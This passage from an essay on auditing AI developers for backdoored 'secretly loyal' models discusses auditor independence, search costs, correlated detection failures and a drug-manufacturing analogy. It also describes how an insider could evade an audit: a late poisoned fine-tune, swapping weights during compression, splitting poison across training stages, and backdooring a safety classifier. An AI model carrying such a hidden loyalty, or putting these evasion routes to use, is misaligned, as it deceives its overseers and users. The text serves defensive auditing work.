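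Auditors also face pressure because the companies they audit pay them. Anthropic pays Faculty, the Accenture-owned firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, though Anthropic has said that evaluation should not work this way. The Illinois law prohibits a financial interest between developer and auditor and forbids the developer to make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so a firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and at level 3 and above they want someone other than the audited company to pay.

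Critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often regard advanced AI as a major danger (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). A government body would not depend on developers for its income, but it could face political pressure. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House's relationship with the US government's AI safety centre was raising concerns about the centre's independence. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

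## Using records and model tests together

Auditors often get only part of the access they want, and rarely have time to use all of it. They can use their time and access better if they choose model tests based on what the records show, and look for records that might explain any odd behaviour they find in the model.

### Narrowing a search of the model

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model has a secret loyalty, but doesn't know whom it favours or what triggers it. To illustrate, say there are 1,000 possible beneficiaries and 1,000 possible triggers, and the auditor holds 20 test conversations for each pair, as many as Lamerton and Roger ran in each of their automated audits. The whole search takes

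1,000 × 1,000 × 20 = 20 million conversations

Now suppose the auditor also has the fine-tuning data, and an AI monitor flags a few dozen suspicious examples in it. Between them, these examples mention 10 people who might benefit and 50 situations that might be triggers. Testing every combination takes

10 × 50 × 20 = 10,000 conversations

At ten cents a conversation, the cost falls from $2 million to $1,000.

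The short list also produces fewer false leads. If the test flags 1% of the wrong pairs, the full search gives the auditor about 10,000 false leads, and the short list gives about five. The auditor can also run more conversations per pair, which may be necessary. When Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned data, automated auditors given full knowledge of the loyalty got the model to reveal it in only 3 of 60 conversations. At that rate, 20 conversations about exactly the right pair would miss the loyalty 36% of the time. Reducing this to 5% takes 59 conversations per pair, or 29,500 for the short list and 59 million for the full search.

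Other records can also shorten the list of beneficiaries. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay from 2026, estimates about 25 high-priority candidates, mainly senior officials and the leaders of AI companies. Adding every technical employee with access to the training systems brings the total to perhaps 500 to 2,000. An access log could reduce that to the handful of people who changed the fine-tuning data. The essay calls both numbers tractably small, which seems right for beneficiaries, but nobody has a comparable list of triggers. With 25 beneficiaries and 1,000 triggers, the search still takes 500,000 conversations, and it would miss a password made of random letters because no list of triggers would include it.

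A short list can also be wrong. An insider might plant examples that point to an innocent politician, and then no number of conversations about the 500 listed pairs would expose the real loyalty. Testing random pairs from outside the list would hardly help, since another 10,000 conversations would cover only 0.05% of those pairs. Testing the most powerful likely beneficiaries makes more sense, whether or not the data mentions them.

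### From odd behaviour back to the records

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, by Kwon and colleagues, reports that in July 2025 xAI's model Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI, which Musk founded, said that this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of its own origins. An auditor who sees only the model's behaviour can't tell whether that is true, because a deliberate loyalty could produce the same behaviour. An auditor who also has the training records could search the fine-tuning data and the graders' instructions for Musk's name.

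Suppose an auditor finds similar behaviour in a model whose developer fine-tuned it on 2 million examples and saved 100 checkpoints. These numbers are again illustrative. The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Write 200 political questions and measure how often the model looks up its owner's opinions.
2. Ask the same questions of earlier checkpoints. If the behaviour appears suddenly between two of them, the cause is probably among the 20,000 examples in between, or in a change to the settings or rewards.
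3. Search those examples for the owner's name. If 300 mention it, one person can read them in five hours at a minute each. Reading all 2 million would take about 17 years of full-time work.
4. Go back to the earlier checkpoint and repeat the training without the 300 examples. If the behaviour no longer appears, but does appear when the auditor leaves out 300 random examples instead, the suspicious ones probably caused it.

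The last step matters because the logs only show what happened at about the same time as the change. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to test every checkpoint automatically. If developers do this, the results for step 2 might already exist.

They list step 3, finding the examples responsible for a known behaviour, among the open problems in data auditing. But they consider it easier than filtering out poison in general, because there may be only a few kinds of catastrophically bad behaviour to look for. Searching for a name would still fail against poison like Phantom Transfer, which never mentions its target. The auditor could instead sort the 20,000 examples by supplier and repeat the training several times, leaving out a different supplier each time.

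Anthropic found the mistranslated training data behind Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers in a similar way, by tracing a visible symptom to the examples that caused it. Without the symptom, the researchers would have had little reason to look at those examples.

### When several methods miss the same fault

An auditor who uses several methods may still miss a fault, and the chance of this depends on how the methods fail. For illustration, suppose that a data check misses a fault with probability 0.5, a review of the logs with probability 0.6, and a black-box test of the model with probability 0.9. If the misses are independent, all three methods miss it with probability

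0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27

But misses may not be independent. Out of 100 faults, the data check finds 50, the log review 40 and the black-box test 10. The number that escape all three depends on how far these groups overlap:

| Overlap | Faults that escape |
|---|---|
| Each method finds different faults | 0 |
| The methods succeed or fail independently | 27 |
| The other two methods find only faults that the data check also finds | 50 |

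A weak method can therefore be worth adding if it finds faults the others miss. The black-box test finds only 10 faults in each case, but in the first row nothing else would have found them.

The worst case is likely when the misses have a common cause, such as one developer supplying all the evidence. A dishonest developer could train a clean model alongside the poisoned one and give the auditor the clean data, the clean logs and the clean model. All three methods would then fail together. Suppose this happens in 20% of cases and the misses are independent in the rest. To keep each method's overall miss rate the same, the rates in the remaining cases have to be 0.375, 0.5 and 0.875. The chance that all three miss is then

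0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.5 × 0.875 ≈ 0.33

If the developer deceived the auditor in half of all cases, the figure would be 0.5. Adding more methods that rely on the developer's material can never reduce the figure below the share of cases in which the developer deceives the auditor. An auditor can get below that limit only with evidence from elsewhere, such as a cloud company's usage records or answers the auditor obtained from the public model as an ordinary customer.

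*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven methods for making AI safe against seven ways they can fail. It likewise notes that combining methods with identical weaknesses protects no better than using one of them.

Attackers can also create a common cause by choosing a fault that every method is bad at finding. For example, when Lamerton and Roger diluted their poisoned data, the secret loyalty became harder to find in both the data and the model. The figure of 0.27 is therefore probably too optimistic for a competent attack. It may be more realistic for an accidental fault, which isn't designed to evade the audit.

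Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If three independent methods each wrongly flag 5% of clean models, about 14% of clean models will receive at least one false flag. An auditor should therefore treat a single flag as a reason to examine the other evidence before accusing anyone.

### The comparison with drug manufacture

Drug makers have a similar problem. Some tests destroy the product, so they can test only a sample. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives an example in its guidance on filling medicines under sterile conditions. If 0.1% of a batch of 10,000 units are contaminated, a sterility test of 20 units would pass the batch 98% of the time. The calculation is the same as for a rare trigger in a language model: 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98.

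The FDA's *Process Validation* (2011), which advises drug makers on how to check their manufacturing, concludes that inspecting and testing a drug during or after manufacture is not enough to assure its quality. The 1987 version, *Guideline on General Principles*, said more bluntly that quality "cannot be inspected or tested into the finished product". The guidance is not binding, but US law requires drug makers to validate their processes. This means collecting evidence, from design through commercial production, that the process consistently yields a good product. They also have to keep checking as materials, equipment and staff change.

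Manufacturers must still test the finished drug, and the FDA expects them to combine these tests with the production records. The sterility sample should include units from the beginning, middle and end of the run, and from around any interruption. If microbes grow in the sample, investigators check the records for a cause, such as an unusually high particle count in the air while the machine was filling the containers.

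The comparison with drug manufacturing is a good argument for keeping training records, but it fails in an important way because nobody knows of a training process that guarantees a safe model, and no test can confirm that a model has no hidden objective. A drug maker can make several batches, measure their purity and strength, and establish that its process yields a good product. Following that process is then evidence that the drug is good. When an AI developer follows its declared process, that shows only that the developer did what it said it would. Developers also change their methods from one leading model to the next, so they have less opportunity to learn from repetition.

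Developers can still test the parts of the process where the right result is clear. For example, they can check whether their filter removes known bad documents, whether the graders ever receive the model's private reasoning, and whether the release system rejects a file with the wrong hash.

### A short fine-tune after the audit

The release system matters because an insider can wait until the audit is over to tamper with the model. Suppose the auditor has checked the data, confirmed that the declared training run produced the final weights, and tested the model. If an engineer then fine-tunes a copy on 60,000 conversations that create a secret loyalty and puts that copy into the company's product, the audit report will still be accurate, but it will describe a model that nobody is using.

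The end of training is a realistic time for an attacker to add a secret loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a loyalty added then is most likely to survive, because no later training can erode it. However, companies keep updating their models after release, so the attacker can't be sure which stage will be the last.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions no longer holds. In this case, the report would include the hash of the audited weights, and its conclusions would lapse as soon as the company used a file with a different hash.

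### Banerjee and Aarne's layered defence

Banerjee and Aarne propose four layers of defence, on the principle that no single one is reliable. Here is what each could do about the late fine-tune:

| Layer | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Security of the training and release systems | Stops one person from releasing a model alone, and detects a changed file |
| Data audits | None, if the auditors never receive the extra conversations |
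| Model audits | Might detect the loyalty if someone tests the released version, but could easily miss it |
| AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a model that may be compromised | Might block some of the harmful answers |

The security layer provides most of the protection. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve each release, and someone independent to confirm that the released model matches an approved checkpoint. They also want regular hash checks of the model serving customers, ideally enforced by hardware. A hash comparison detects a tiny fine-tune as readily as a large one, unlike an estimate of computing power.

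The engineer may have ways around this. If the company normally compresses the weights before release, the hash will change anyway, and the engineer could make the swap at that point. To detect this, the auditor would have to compress the audited weights in the same way and compare the result with the released weights. The engineer could also add the poisoned conversations to the next official update, so that colleagues approve it and the hash matches. But an auditor could then inspect the dataset containing them, which is practical because fine-tuning datasets are small enough.

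The defence is weaker against a senior executive, who may be able to overrule the people who approve releases. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of these measures slow engineers down and that this discourages companies from adopting them. They call all four layers significantly underdeveloped.

### Kwon and colleagues' tests for particular beneficiaries

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue that a secret loyalty, unlike an accidental fault, has to benefit somebody in particular, so defenders can list the likely beneficiaries and test for each. In their summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, they describe putting the model in situations where a likely beneficiary's interests are at stake and comparing its behaviour with a matched control. With white-box access, an auditor could also look for signs that the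 model gives one person a special role in deciding how to act, though these may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge of a famous person.

If someone fine-tunes the model after the audit, the audited version is an unusually good control, because the auditor can hold the same conversations with both versions. Suppose the released version encourages an extreme user in 8 out of 20 conversations and the audited version does so in 1 out of 20. If the two versions behaved alike, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, which is enough to justify a larger test. The hashes would already have shown that someone changed the model, and the conversations could show what the change did. The auditor would probably find nothing if the engineer's chosen beneficiary was not on the list, or if none of the conversations included the right trigger.

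Kwon and colleagues also recommend that companies by default trust nobody with access to the training pipeline, including executives. They add that governments should get their testing tools from a different source than the AI systems they test. A separate source would help if the engineer could also tamper with the company's own safety monitor. Their summary cites a 2026 experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor into a classifier that screens for harmful content. An attacker might also split the poison between an early stage of training and a late one, so that each part looks harmless by itself. An auditor who discovered the late fine-tune would then have to examine its data together with the earlier data.

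Customers can also use models from several developers, an option included in both pairs of proposals. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests having the models check each other's work, since one attacker is unlikely to have compromised every company. The models' failures would then be closer to independent in the earlier calculation. But the essay also predicts that one company will probably pull ahead of the rest, which would leave its customers without an equally capable model for comparison.

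### The objection that process audits become paperwork

A sceptic could reply that people are harmed by what a model does, not by gaps in its records. A company can keep thorough training records and still produce a dangerous model. Auditors with a long list of documents to review may also start checking whether each document exists instead of whether it is true. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want much more auditing, worry that it could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

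The late fine-tune shows that this worry is justified. An auditor who checked only that the company had a release policy and a signed approval form would pass the engineer's model. So would an auditor who relied only on testing the model's behaviour, if the loyalty was as narrow as the ones Lamerton and Roger created. Comparing the hashes would expose the change without the auditor having to guess the beneficiary or the trigger, provided the auditor could get the hash of the model actually in use.

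Auditors can reduce the risk of relying on inaccurate records by preferring checks that a false record would fail. For example, they can rerun a filter on the original web pages instead of reading a description of it, and match a training log against the cloud company's bill instead of just confirming that the log exists. The argument against relying on records is much stronger for common faults, because a tester can find those quickly and the company should fix them whether or not the records show the cause.
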